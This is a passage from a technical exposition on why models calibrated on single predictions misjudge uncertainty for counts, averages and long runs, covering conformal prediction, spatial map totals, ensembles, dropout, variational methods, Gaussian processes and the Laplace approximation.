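*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a more troubling case. In the regression problems it studies, a forecaster who updates after each observation is guaranteed a total log loss close to that of the best parameter, with an excess that grows only logarithmically. Yet the posterior may not concentrate near that parameter. It can spread over several poor values whose average predicts well but resembles no single member of the model. The paper calls this "bad" misspecification, and shows informally that it can't occur if every average of distributions in the model is also in the model. It makes $-\ln w$ less reassuring for joint predictions, because $w$, the posterior weight near the best parameter, may remain small however much data there is. A good record on single predictions wouldn't reveal the problem. A mixture of poor parameter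 values can predict the next outcome very well and the next hundred much worse, because each value then has to account for all hundred outcomes at once.

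## Why models calibrated on single predictions fail on counts, averages and long runs

The usual tests of calibration ignore dependence altogether. A *reliability diagram* sorts a model's predictions into bins by their stated probability, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and plots how often the predicted event happened in each bin. *Expected calibration error* condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_J$, it is

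$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\big|,$$

where $\text{freq}$ is the observed frequency in the bin and $\text{conf}$ is the average stated probability.

If each coin in the earlier bag of 1,000 fixed coins, half of them all-heads, is tossed twice, the forecaster makes 2,000 predictions of 0.5 and 1,000 tosses land heads, so the calibration error is zero. A bag of 1,000 fair coins that produced 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses would have the same calibration error, but only about half as many of its coins would land heads both times. Swapping outcomes between predictions in the same bin does not change any term of the formula, even though it destroys the pairing of the tosses. To distinguish the bags, a test has to keep the two tosses of each coin together, much as one might collect two labels for the same image.

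Shared errors can still affect calibration error. If a forecaster states 0.5 for each of 2,000 tosses of a coin that always lands on the same side, the observed frequency of heads is 0 or 1 and the calibration error is 0.5. A forecaster who stated 0.5 because they believed the coin was fair would get the same error if every toss landed heads, so calibration error doesn't distinguish a wrong marginal from a right one with a shared error.

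*Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 8.1% for a confidence score derived from entropy, and presents this as a sign of good calibration. The figure compares individual map pixels with reference labels. It is little help in estimating how far off the total area of tree crops could be, because that depends on whether the pixels tend to be wrong together.

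### The average of a hundred outcomes

The normal example makes the size of the problem easy to calculate. The average of the next $m$ outcomes, $\bar Y$, is the unknown mean $\theta$ plus the average of $m$ independent noise terms, each with variance $\tau^2$. With a flat prior and $n$ past observations, the forecaster's uncertainty about $\theta$ has variance $\tau^2/n$ and the averaged noise has variance $\tau^2/m$, so

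$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \tau^2\left(\frac1m + \frac1n\right).$$

Averaging over more outcomes shrinks the first term but not the second. Adding up the variances and covariances of the individual outcomes gives the same answer in a different form:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\,\tau^2\left(1 + \frac1n\right) + m(m-1)\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\right].$$

The product of the posterior predictives keeps the $m$ variances and drops the $m(m-1)$ covariances, which leaves $\tau^2(1 + 1/n)/m$. The correct variance is larger by a factor of

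$$\frac{n+m}{n+1} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two future outcomes. The factor $1 + (m-1)\rho$ applies to the sum or average of any outcomes that have equal variances and equal correlations, normal or not.

With ten past observations, $\rho$ is only 1/11. For the average of the next hundred outcomes, though, the factor is 10: the correct variance is $0.11\tau^2$ and the product's is $0.011\tau^2$. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 of the product's standard deviations either way, which is only $1.96/\sqrt{10} = 0.62$ of the correct ones. It contains the average 46% of the time. The table gives the actual coverage of nominal 95% intervals after ten observations:

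| Outcomes averaged | Plug-in product | Product of posterior predictives | Joint posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 83% | 85% | 95% |
| 100 | 45% | 46% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 16% | 95% |

Correcting the marginals raises coverage from 94% to the nominal 95% for a single outcome, but only from 45% to 46% for the average of a hundred. This matches the log-loss comparison, where correct marginals also recovered little of the plug-in's loss. The coverage figures don't depend on the prior, because the gap between the past and future averages has variance $\tau^2(1/m + 1/n)$ whatever the true mean is. They are therefore also the frequencies one would see over many repeated data sets.

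The problem shrinks as $n$ grows relative to $m$. After 1,000 observations, the product's interval for the average of the next hundred contains that average 94% of the time, but its interval for the average of the next 100,000 would again be far too narrow. Mittal and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty by letting $m$ grow large, so that the variance of the average approaches the posterior variance of $\theta$, which is the epistemic part alone. Under the product prediction, that variance goes to zero, which would be correct only if $\theta$ were already known.

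A test of one trained model on single outcomes can easily miss all this. Suppose the average of the ten past observations is $0.32\tau$ above the true mean, which is one standard error. Then 95.0% of future outcomes still fall inside the product's 95% intervals for single outcomes, but only 13% of hundred-outcome averages fall inside its 95% intervals for those averages. If the past average equalled the true mean, both figures would be 96%. The 46% in the table is an average over possible training sets.

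Cutting a large test set into groups of a hundred therefore does not give many independent checks. Every group has the same error in $\bar y$, so the intervals for the group averages tend to succeed or fail together. Estimating the 46% requires many training sets, or at least many separate problems with unrelated errors.

### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Counts of rare events have the same problem, and here the product can be wrong by a factor of thousands. Suppose a system has completed 1,000 trials without a failure, and every success rate was equally likely beforehand. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1001/1002. The chance that the next 10,000 all succeed is, by the chain rule,

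$$\frac{1001}{1002} \times \frac{1002}{1003} \times \cdots \times \frac{11000}{11001} = \frac{1001}{11001} \approx 9.1\%.$$

The product prediction instead uses the first fraction for all 10,000 factors, which gives $(1001/1002)^{10000}$, or about 0.005%, too low by a factor of about 2,000.

One might conclude that multiplying is at least cautious, since it makes a clean record look nearly impossible. But it understates the chance of many failures too:

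| Failures in the next 10,000 trials | Joint prediction | Product prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 0.005% |
| 5 to 15 | 40% | 92% |
| 30 or more | 5.7% | 0.00002% |

Both predictions have a mean of 9.98 failures, but they differ in how they treat the failure rate. After 1,000 clean trials, the posterior gives a 9.5% chance that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 and a 3.5% chance that it is above 1 in 300. The product of single predictions treats the rate as exactly 1 in 1,002, so very good and very bad runs could come only from chance in the individual trials, which mostly averages out over 10,000 trials.

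The correlation behind this is only 1/1003 between any two future trials, far too small to notice in pairs of trials. Yet over 10,000 trials it multiplies the variance of the count by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, or about 11, so the standard deviation is 10.5 failures instead of the 3.2 that independence would give. Finding that pairs of outcomes are nearly independent therefore doesn't justify treating thousands of them as independent when adding them up.

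The 9.1% is itself somewhat doubtful, because with no failures on record it depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, puts the chance of 10,000 further successes at about 30%. Multiplying the marginals under that prior gives 0.7%. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about the joint prediction by a factor of three, but under either prior, multiplying the marginals causes a much larger error than switching priors.

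### Conformal prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* has the same problem, even though it needs neither a prior nor a correct model. In its split version, the forecaster sets aside $n$ labelled *calibration examples* that the model has not trained on and scores the model's error on each, for instance by absolute error. To allow a miss rate of $\alpha$, the forecaster takes the $b$-th smallest score, where $b = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, and predicts that each new outcome will lie within that distance of the model's prediction.

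The $n$ sorted calibration scores divide the line into $n+1$ gaps, counting the two ends. If the old and new examples are exchangeable and no scores tie, a new score is equally likely to land in any gap. Since $b$ of the gaps lie below the threshold, the interval covers the new outcome with probability $b/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

That guarantee is for one outcome, averaged over the possible calibration samples. Every later interval uses the same threshold, so if the calibration examples happened to be easy, all the intervals are too narrow at once. The $n$ sorted calibration scores leave $n+1$ gaps, counting the two ends, and Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, work out the joint distribution of the gaps in which $m$ new scores land. It is the same as the joint distribution of the colours of $m$ draws from a *Pólya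 urn*, the kind used earlier to illustrate de Finetti's theorem, but starting with $n+1$ balls of different colours, one for each gap.

A ball is added after each draw because a new score splits its gap in two. The next score is equally likely to land in any of the $n+2$ gaps that now exist, and two of those gaps make up the one that was split.

If one only asks whether each interval covers its outcome, the colours reduce to two, with $b$ balls for "covered" and $g = n+1-b$ for "missed". The number covered then has a *beta-binomial* distribution:

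$$P(k \text{ of } m \text{ covered}) = \binom{m}{k}\frac{B(b+k,\; g+m-k)}{B(b,\,g)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proves this by the chain rule. If $k$ of the first $j$ intervals have covered their outcomes, the next one does so with probability $(b+k)/(n+1+j)$, which is Laplace's rule with $b$ and $g$ imaginary outcomes in place of one of each. The failure-free trials are the case $b = 1001$ and $g = 1$. The chance that 10,000 new scores all stay below the largest of 1,001 calibration scores is again 1001/11001.

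A more typical example has 99 calibration examples, a miss rate of 10% and 100 new outcomes. Then $b = 90$ and $g = 10$, and the expected number covered is 90. If the intervals succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation of that number would be 3.0. The correlation between any two intervals is $1/(n+2) = 1/101$, which raises the standard deviation to 4.2. The chance that 80 or fewer outcomes are covered is 2.3%, and the chance that 98 or more are covered is 1.6%. Each chance would be 0.2% if the intervals were independent.

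As the number of new outcomes $m$ grows, the share covered settles at a value that still varies from one calibration sample to another, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for samples of 99 examples. According to Marques's table, keeping long-run coverage within 5 points of a nominal 90% with 95% probability takes 128 calibration examples, and keeping it within 1 point takes 3,448.

Gazin and colleagues also bound how far the share of missed outcomes can exceed its nominal level. The bound holds for all levels at once, so it remains valid if someone picks the level after looking at the results. It depends mainly on an effective sample size of $nm/(n+m)$, which is about 50 in this example and never exceeds the smaller of $n$ and $m$. Its reciprocal is the $1/m + 1/n$ in the normal example, so after ten observations, the average of the next hundred outcomes is as uncertain as an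 average of about nine outcomes around a known mean.

All of these results require the calibration and test scores to be exchangeable. *Asymptotics for conformal inference* (2024) notes that the connection to urns is no longer straightforward when the test data come from a different distribution.

### Carbon in the Atlantic Forest

People often use maps made by machine learning to compute totals. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026), for example, estimates how much carbon the trees of Brazil's Atlantic Forest hold. A neural network predicts canopy height from satellite data, and a curve, $\text{carbon} = a \times \text{height}^b$, converts the height of each 30-metre pixel to carbon. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ come from 124 forest plots, and any error in them affects the carbon estimate for every pixel.

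This hardly matters for a single pixel, where the scatter of individual stands around the curve accounts for 97.3% of the variance and uncertainty in its coefficients accounts for the remaining 2.7%. For the whole forest, almost all of the error comes from the coefficients. The estimated average is 68.8 tonnes of carbon per hectare with a standard error of 2.4, which corresponds to about 68 million tonnes on the total of 1,944 million.

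Multiplying single predictions would have treated the pixel errors as independent. The median standard error of a pixel is 21.1 tonnes per hectare, and the forest covers about 300 million pixels. Dividing the first number by the square root of the second gives a standard error of the mean of roughly 0.001 tonnes per hectare, about 2,000 times smaller than 2.4. The error on the total would be roughly 34,000 tonnes instead of 68 million. The researchers warn users not to add up the pixel variances as if they were independent, and supply a separate layer of one-kilometre averages that includes the shared term.

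Even the 2.4 is probably too small. It leaves out error in the canopy heights, though the network underestimates tall trees and this part of the error doesn't average out over an area. It also leaves out any correlation between pixels in the scatter around the curve, though neighbouring stands may well depart from the curve in the same direction.

The joint formula used so far assumes that outcomes are independent once $\theta$ is known. That covers dependence through a shared coefficient, but errors at neighbouring places on a map can remain correlated even when $\theta$ is known, because those places have things in common that the model leaves out. Wadoux and Heuvelink (2023), in *Uncertainty of spatial averages and totals of natural resource maps*, give the variance of a map average with all its covariances, and name published maps of forest carbon fluxes and of element stocks in drylands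 whose totals were calculated assuming uncorrelated errors.

Local correlation slows the cancelling of errors but doesn't stop it. *Scientists yet to consider spatial correlation in assessing uncertainty of spatial averages* (Wadoux and Heuvelink, 2025) reports a simulation in which enlarging the area from 100 to 129,600 square kilometres cut the variance of the average error by 99.9% when the errors were uncorrelated and by 91.6% when they were correlated over distances of around 10 kilometres. The article also criticises studies that make the opposite mistake of averaging the standard deviations of the pixels, which amounts to assuming that no errors cancel and so greatly overstates the uncertainty.

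How much local correlation matters depends on the size of the area relative to the distance over which errors are correlated. In the 2023 article, the relative error of predicted soil carbon in France falls from 74% at a point to 11% for a department and 1% for the whole country. For plant biomass in the Congo basin, the errors were only weakly correlated and mostly cancelled. But *From pixels to parcels* (Johnson, Domke and colleagues, 2024) found that for parcels of up to 2,500 acres in New York State, variance not explained by the model, largely due to spatial correlation, outweighed all other sources of error. Owners and carbon buyers usually care about areas of about that size. Correlation between neighbours is therefore the most important thing to model correctly for a small parcel, while for a country the shared coefficients are more likely to matter most.

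Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, a guide to making maps from satellite data, point out that the uncertainty a map has to report limits which models its makers can use. A network that outputs only a mean and a variance for each pixel gives no covariances between pixels, and nobody can recover them from the finished map.

### Checking and repairing joint calibration

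The obvious remedy is to test calibration on the quantities people will use, by stating an interval for each total or average and counting how often the interval contains the true value. But independent cases are scarce. The Atlantic Forest, for example, has only one total, which nobody will ever measure directly.

Joint predictions are easier to test on weather, because a forecaster gets a new set of outcomes every few hours. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) describes a model that forecasts five weather variables together, including their correlations, and tests it at 96 stations. Replacing the learned correlations with independence, while keeping each variable's variance, worsened the joint log loss by 2.3 to 4.6 nats per station.

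The researchers also check calibration with the squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$d^2 = (y - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y - \mu),$$

which measures how far the outcomes $y$ fall from the forecast mean $\mu$, in units set by the forecast covariance $\Sigma$. If the mean and covariance are right, $d^2$ averages 5 for five variables. Rescaling the forecasts cut the average departure from 5 from 0.78 to 0.45 for forecasts one hour ahead, and from 1.32 to 0.61 at twelve hours.

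This check also fails to detect when a forecast leaves out every correlation. If the forecast mean and variances are right, the average of $d^2$ is still exactly 5, because with a diagonal $\Sigma$, $d^2$ is the sum of five squared errors, each divided by its own variance. In the normal example, the product prediction for a hundred outcomes passes with an average of exactly 100, although its variance for their mean is ten times too small. The prediction is slightly too wide in the 99 other directions, and these errors cancel in the average. The average of $d^2$ is a good test of the overall scale, but testing the dependence requires another measure, such as the joint log loss.

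*Multivariate rank histograms* are another option. The forecaster draws many sets of outcomes from the joint prediction, reduces each set to one number, and records where the number for the real outcomes ranks among them. Over many cases, a calibrated forecast gives every rank equally often. The result depends on which number is used. The product prediction in the normal example passes if the number is the first outcome alone, but fails clearly if it is the average, because the real average falls outside the middle 95% of the drawn averages more than half the time.

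Repairing a joint forecast is harder than testing it. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) notes that methods which encourage calibration during training mostly address one outcome at a time, and that recalibrating a joint distribution afterwards often requires its full cumulative distribution function. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which corrects each marginal separately and then estimates the dependence between outcomes from where each one fell within its predicted distribution in each past case. This suits weather variables, whose relationships recur from day to day. It helps much less with an error fixed by a single training set, because the past cases then contain only one example of that error.

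When there are too few past cases to estimate the dependence, a forecaster can still check which conclusions hold under every possible dependence. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, does this for inflation figures, which statistical agencies publish and later revise. The revised figure equals the forecast plus its error against the first published figure plus the revision. In one of Kuang's examples, the error and the revision are both standard normal, and the forecast change in inflation is −2.4. The probability that inflation slows is about 96% if the two are independent, but just under 90% if their correlation is 0.8, even though the marginals are the same. Across all possible dependences, the probability could be as low as 77%, so anyone who requires 95% confidence should not announce a slowdown on this evidence. With a forecast of −4, the lowest possible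 probability is above 95%, so the dependence no longer matters for that conclusion.

Such bounds are less useful for long averages. In the normal example, the marginals alone allow the variance of a hundred-outcome average to be anything from zero to $1.1\tau^2$. The correct value is $0.11\tau^2$, a tenth of the maximum, and calculating it requires a model of what the outcomes have in common.

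## How ensembles, dropout and other methods form joint predictions

Nobody can compute the exact average over the posterior for a large neural network. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, a handful of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network is a *member*. If the $M$ members have weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, the joint prediction for $n$ outcomes becomes

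$$\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_m).$$

People mostly use ensembles to improve single predictions, so their code averages the members' probabilities at each input and throws the separate outputs away. Anyone who multiplies those averages gets

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_m)\right],$$

which is a product prediction, however many members went into it.

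### Two members that disagree

Suppose one member gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives two occurrences a probability of 0.25. Multiplying within each member first gives ½(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41. The full joint prediction is:

| Two members | Second occurs | Second doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First occurs | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First doesn't | 0.09 | 0.41 |

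After one occurrence, the probability of another is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, because the occurrence raises the weight of the member that predicted 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.9. The joint prediction for ten occurrences in a row is 17%, while multiplying the single predictions gives 0.1%.

The same arithmetic works when the two inputs differ. The covariance between two yes-or-no outcomes is

$$\frac1M \sum_{m} p_m(x_1)\,p_m(x_2) - \bar p(x_1)\,\bar p(x_2),$$

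where $p_m$ is member $m$'s probability and $\bar p$ is the average. If the member that gives 0.9 at the first input gives 0.1 at the second, and the other member does the reverse, the probability that both events occur is only 0.09. The averages are 0.5 at both inputs, as before. So it matters which member made which prediction, and a file of averaged probabilities is no help to someone who wants the joint prediction later.

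Osband and colleagues describe ensembles, dropout and Markov chain sampling of the posterior in one framework. Each method draws a network at random. To form a joint prediction, it uses that same network at every input before drawing another.

### Whole sentences or one word at a time

In translation and speech recognition, each output is a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). An ensemble can average its members' probabilities for whole sequences or separately at each token. Malinin and Gales (2020) compared the two methods in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, using ten networks for translation and six for speech recognition.

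Averaging at each token differs somewhat from a product prediction because every network takes the earlier tokens as input when predicting the next. But it keeps the networks' weights equal throughout, whereas averaging the probabilities of whole sequences gives more weight to the networks that predicted the earlier tokens well, as Bayes' rule requires.

The Bayesian order did slightly worse on every task than averaging at each token. In English-to-German translation it scored 29.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, against 30.1. On the harder of two speech tests it got 12.6% of words wrong, against 11.3%. Malinin and Gales suggest that the search procedure is responsible, because it builds a sentence token by token and so may suit averages taken the same way. On that harder speech test, log loss on the correct sequences was also higher, at 0.58 nats per token for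 averaging whole sequences and 0.48 for averaging at each token, although they describe the two orders as equivalent on this measure. The search procedure can't explain this gap, because it isn't used to score the correct sequences.

A more likely explanation is that none of the networks is right. Averaging over whole sequences assumes that one member generated the entire sentence, so the average's log loss on a sentence can never be lower than the best member's on that sentence. Averaging at each token can beat every member, because one network may be good at names and another at verbs. Multiplying within members makes sense only if their errors persist from one outcome to the next. If the errors change from token to token, it can make the joint prediction worse.

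### At most ln *M* nats

Even if errors do persist, an ensemble can represent only so much uncertainty. Let $J$ be the unknown member that generates the outcomes, with each of the $M$ members equally likely. The information that the outcomes give about $J$ is the entropy of $J$ before seeing them minus its average entropy afterwards:

$$I[Y_{1:n}; J] = H[J] - H[J \mid Y_{1:n}] \le H[J] = \ln M.$$

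The inequality holds because the entropy of a discrete variable can't be negative. For any $n$, the limit is 1.61 nats for five members, 2.30 for ten and 4.61 for a hundred. Once the outcomes have identified a member, further outcomes can't reduce the uncertainty about which member applies.

The coin of unknown bias shows what happens when that is too little. Replace the uniform prior with five members whose biases are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The prediction for a single toss is still exactly 50:50, and the probabilities of unbroken runs of heads are:

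| Heads in a row | Exact joint prediction | Five members | Product prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.000005 | about $10^{-30}$ |

For ten tosses, five members are nearly as good as a continuum. For a hundred heads in a row, the probability they assign is almost 2,000 times too small, because the ensemble never gives the next head more than 0.9, while Laplace's rule reaches 100/101 by the last toss. On average, a hundred tosses carry about 1.9 nats of information about the bias, which is more than five members can represent. The shortfall depends on the sequence. For a particular sequence with 90 heads, the five members do better than the exact prediction by 1.0 nat, because one of them has the right bias. With 80 heads, which falls between two members, they do worse by 1.7 nats.

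An ensemble reaches the limit much sooner when the model has more parameters. In a well-behaved model with $d$ parameters, after $n$ outcomes have been seen, $m$ new ones give about $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln(1 + m/n)$ nats of information about the parameters. When $m = n$, that is about 0.35 nats per parameter. Since $K$ members can represent at most $\ln K$ nats, five members are too few once the model has five parameters, and a hundred are too few once it has fourteen. This formula is unreliable for large networks, so a large number of weights doesn't show that ensembles are hopeless. An ensemble needs far fewer members to predict a few related outcomes than to predict thousands of varied ones.

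### The bound on entropy and the house numbers

Aldomà and colleagues derive a related limit for a single prediction. For any label $y$, the average of $M$ probabilities is at most the largest of them and at least the largest divided by $M$. Taking minus logarithms and averaging over labels gives

$$L \le H[Y \mid x, D] \le L + \ln M, \qquad L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_m \ln p(Y \mid x, \theta_m)\Big],$$

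where the expectation is under the averaged prediction. The epistemic part of the entropy also can't exceed $\ln M$, since one outcome can't be more informative about the right member than the member's identity is uncertain. They argue that disagreement between members is therefore a poor alarm for unfamiliar inputs, because it reaches its ceiling and can't rise further.

The test of five networks described earlier used photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, on which the networks were about 68% accurate. A fifth of the test images were house numbers from the SVHN dataset, for which none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is correct. The measured entropies all lay within the bounds, as they must for any ensemble. The house numbers didn't have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the ordinary photographs. They were more common among images with high total entropy, but many ordinary photographs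 had high total entropy too, so an entropy threshold that rejected the house numbers would also have rejected those photographs. Detection was even worse when photographs degraded by random noise replaced the house numbers.

Five similar networks trained on the same photographs seem to have responded to house numbers in similar ways, which would explain why the epistemic uncertainty for house numbers didn't stand out. Adding more such networks might not fix this. The ceiling of $\ln 5$ probably isn't the main reason, because a single prediction reaches it only if the five networks' probabilities don't overlap at all, for instance if each network is certain of a different class. If that had happened for the house numbers, their epistemic uncertainty would have stood out.

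Aldomà and colleagues propose modelling $p(x, y \mid D)$, the joint distribution of one input and its label, by multiplying the prediction by the probability density of the input. When they used the true input density, which nobody has in practice, the combined score was much better at picking out images that the ensemble would get wrong. This may help to recognise a house number, but it doesn't give the dependence between outcomes, because $p(x, y \mid D)$ is the same for a fair coin and for a coin that always lands on one unknown side.

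### Dropout with one mask or many

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units on each training pass. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps doing this during prediction and averages the results of several passes. The set of units switched off is called the *mask*. Each mask gives a slightly different network, so masks can serve as ensemble members. A layer of 100 units has $2^{100}$ possible masks, which raises the $\ln M$ limit to 69 nats.

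But a mask acts as a member only if every input in a joint prediction shares it. Suppose there are just two equally likely masks, which lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With a shared mask, two occurrences have a probability of 0.41, as before. If the software draws a new mask for each input, there are four equally likely pairs of masks, and the average is

$$\tfrac14(0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.25.$$

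In general, with independent masks $z_1, \dots, z_n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, z_i)\right] = \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_i \mid x_i, z_i)\big],$$

so redrawing the mask removes all of the dependence and leaves every single prediction unchanged. No test on single predictions could reveal the mistake, and it is an easy one to make, because standard software usually draws a separate mask for every item in a batch.

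*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) presents a method for choosing which images to have labelled, based on an estimate of how much a whole batch of labels would reveal about the model's parameters. Kirsch and colleagues warn that the dropout masks must stay the same across inputs to capture the dependence between labels. When they score images one at a time, they let the masks vary, since the extra noise usually helps there. Joint predictions can also require a lot of computation. The probability of one particular set of labels is easy to compute, but the joint entropy is a sum over all possible sets, and ten images of digits have ten billion. They therefore sum exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch and then switch to 10,000 random samples.

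With dropout, the estimate of how much a batch of labels could reveal about the model is still capped at the logarithm of the number of masks drawn. One experiment on handwritten digits used ten masks for batches of ten images, so its estimate for a whole batch could not exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, which a single ten-way label could reveal by itself.

Sharing the mask across inputs can still produce too little dependence between them. According to *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), predictions from different masks at the same input are "overly correlated" and strongly underestimate the variance. The paper attributes this to training, which requires the same weights to work under every mask and so pushes the predictions towards each other. Members that agree contribute almost nothing to the covariance between inputs, so the joint prediction ends up close to the product of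 the single predictions.

The spread can also be too large. For example, suppose a model has one weight and is trained by squared error to predict an average $\bar y$, with a dropout rate of one half. Software usually doubles the weight when it is on, so the best weight is $\bar y/2$ and the prediction is 0 or $\bar y$ with equal probability. The prediction still varies this much after ten million examples, when almost no epistemic uncertainty should remain. Large networks can reduce the spread by averaging over many units, but a fixed dropout rate does not by itself make the spread shrink as the amount of data grows.

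Using the same masks in training and testing produces something closer to a true ensemble. *Embedded Ensembles* (2022) tried masks that multiply each unit by a random number from a distribution centred on zero. With new masks on every pass, the network learned almost nothing, because an update that helped under one mask was as likely to hurt as to help under the next. It learned well with a fixed set of masks, one for each member, which let each member learn its own function.

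### Distributions over weights

*Variational* methods choose a distribution $q$ over the weights from some convenient family and adjust it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term is larger when the weights fit the data, and the second is larger when $q$ departs from the prior. Maximising the difference is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. To form a joint prediction, one draws a set of weights from $q$, uses the same weights at every input, multiplies the resulting probabilities, and averages the products over many draws. The $\ln M$ limit does not apply to $q$ itself, because $q$ is continuous.

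The most common choice, *Bayes by backprop*, gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Outcomes can still depend on one another under such a $q$, because different inputs use the same weights, but it loses any dependence that comes from correlations between weights. A small linear model shows how much that can be. Let the prediction be $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with independent weights of variance 1 under the prior and noise of variance 1. In all 99 training examples, both features equal 1. The data then determine the sum of the weights quite precisely and give no information about their difference. The exact posterior and the best approximation with independent weights compare as follows:

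| Quantity | Exact posterior | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction at (1, 1) | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Variance at (1, 0) or at (0, 1) | 0.503 | 0.010 |
| Correlation between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −0.99 | 0 |

At inputs that resemble the training data, the approximation is somewhat too cautious. Elsewhere it is far too confident, and it misses that an error at (1, 0) almost exactly predicts the opposite error at (0, 1). Tests only on inputs like the training data would not reveal these failures. *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) also tested a variational method that keeps some correlations between weights within each layer, but neither that method nor Bayes by backprop estimated correlations between predictions well.

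### Gaussian processes and the Laplace approximation

A *Gaussian process* does without weights and puts a distribution directly on functions. Any finite set of function values has a multivariate normal distribution, and a *kernel* $k(x, x')$ gives the prior covariance of the values at $x$ and $x'$. With training inputs $X$ and noise variance $\tau^2$, the covariance after seeing the data is

$$k(x, x') - k(x, X)\big[k(X, X) + \tau^2 I\big]^{-1} k(X, x').$$

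The subtracted term is the part of the shared uncertainty that the training data have removed. The outcomes have this covariance plus independent noise, so the joint prediction for a regression problem has a closed form. Keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix gives the product prediction.

The formula can turn a positive prior correlation into a negative one. Suppose two new inputs lie at equal distances on either side of a single noiseless training point. With a smooth kernel (the squared exponential), if each input has a prior correlation of 0.7 with the training point, the two inputs have a prior correlation of 0.24 with each other. After training, their covariance is 0.24 − 0.49 = −0.25, and their correlation is −0.49. The function must pass through the training point, so if it is higher than expected on the left, it is probably sloping down and will be lower than expected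 on the right.

Exact Gaussian processes are expensive, since the cost grows with the cube of the number of training examples. For most neural methods, Wang and colleagues instead estimate the covariance from $M$ sampled functions $f_1, \dots, f_M$:

$$\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\big)\big(f_m(x') - \bar f(x')\big).$$

The covariance matrix of an ensemble's predictions has a rank of at most $M - 1$, because the $M$ members' deviations from their mean add up to zero. Five members predicting a hundred outcomes can therefore disagree in at most four independent directions, and the ensemble represents no uncertainty about the function in the other 96. Four directions are plenty if the only shared error is in the overall level, as in the example of normal outcomes with an unknown mean, but far too few if there are dozens of separate sources of uncertainty.

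The *Laplace approximation* gets a covariance out of one trained network. It takes the most probable weights $\hat\theta$ and measures how sharply the log posterior curves around them. The curvature matrix $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of minus the log posterior, gives a normal approximation to the posterior with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The *linearised* version also replaces the network by a straight-line approximation in its weights,

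$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \hat\theta) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. Since a linear function of normal variables is normal, the function values follow a Gaussian process with covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big[f(x), f(x')\big] = J(x)\, H^{-1} J(x')^\top.$$

Two inputs therefore share an error to the extent that the same uncertain combinations of weights affect both. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) explains that the mean is the original network's output. Adding the approximation after training therefore doesn't change the network's mean prediction in a regression problem.

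In the linear model with two features, the method is exact, so it recovers the correlation of −0.99. But for a network with a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify it. Keeping only the diagonal of $H$ gives the same result for the two-feature model as independent weights do, with a correlation of zero. Another common simplification is to apply the approximation only to the last layer, which keeps the correlations among that layer's weights but treats all earlier layers as known.

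Classification takes one more step because class probabilities aren't normally distributed. To get a joint prediction, one draws functions from the Gaussian process, converts each to class probabilities, multiplies the probabilities of the labels within each draw, and averages the products across draws. Faster formulas compute the averaged probabilities at an input directly from the variance there, but they give only marginal predictions.

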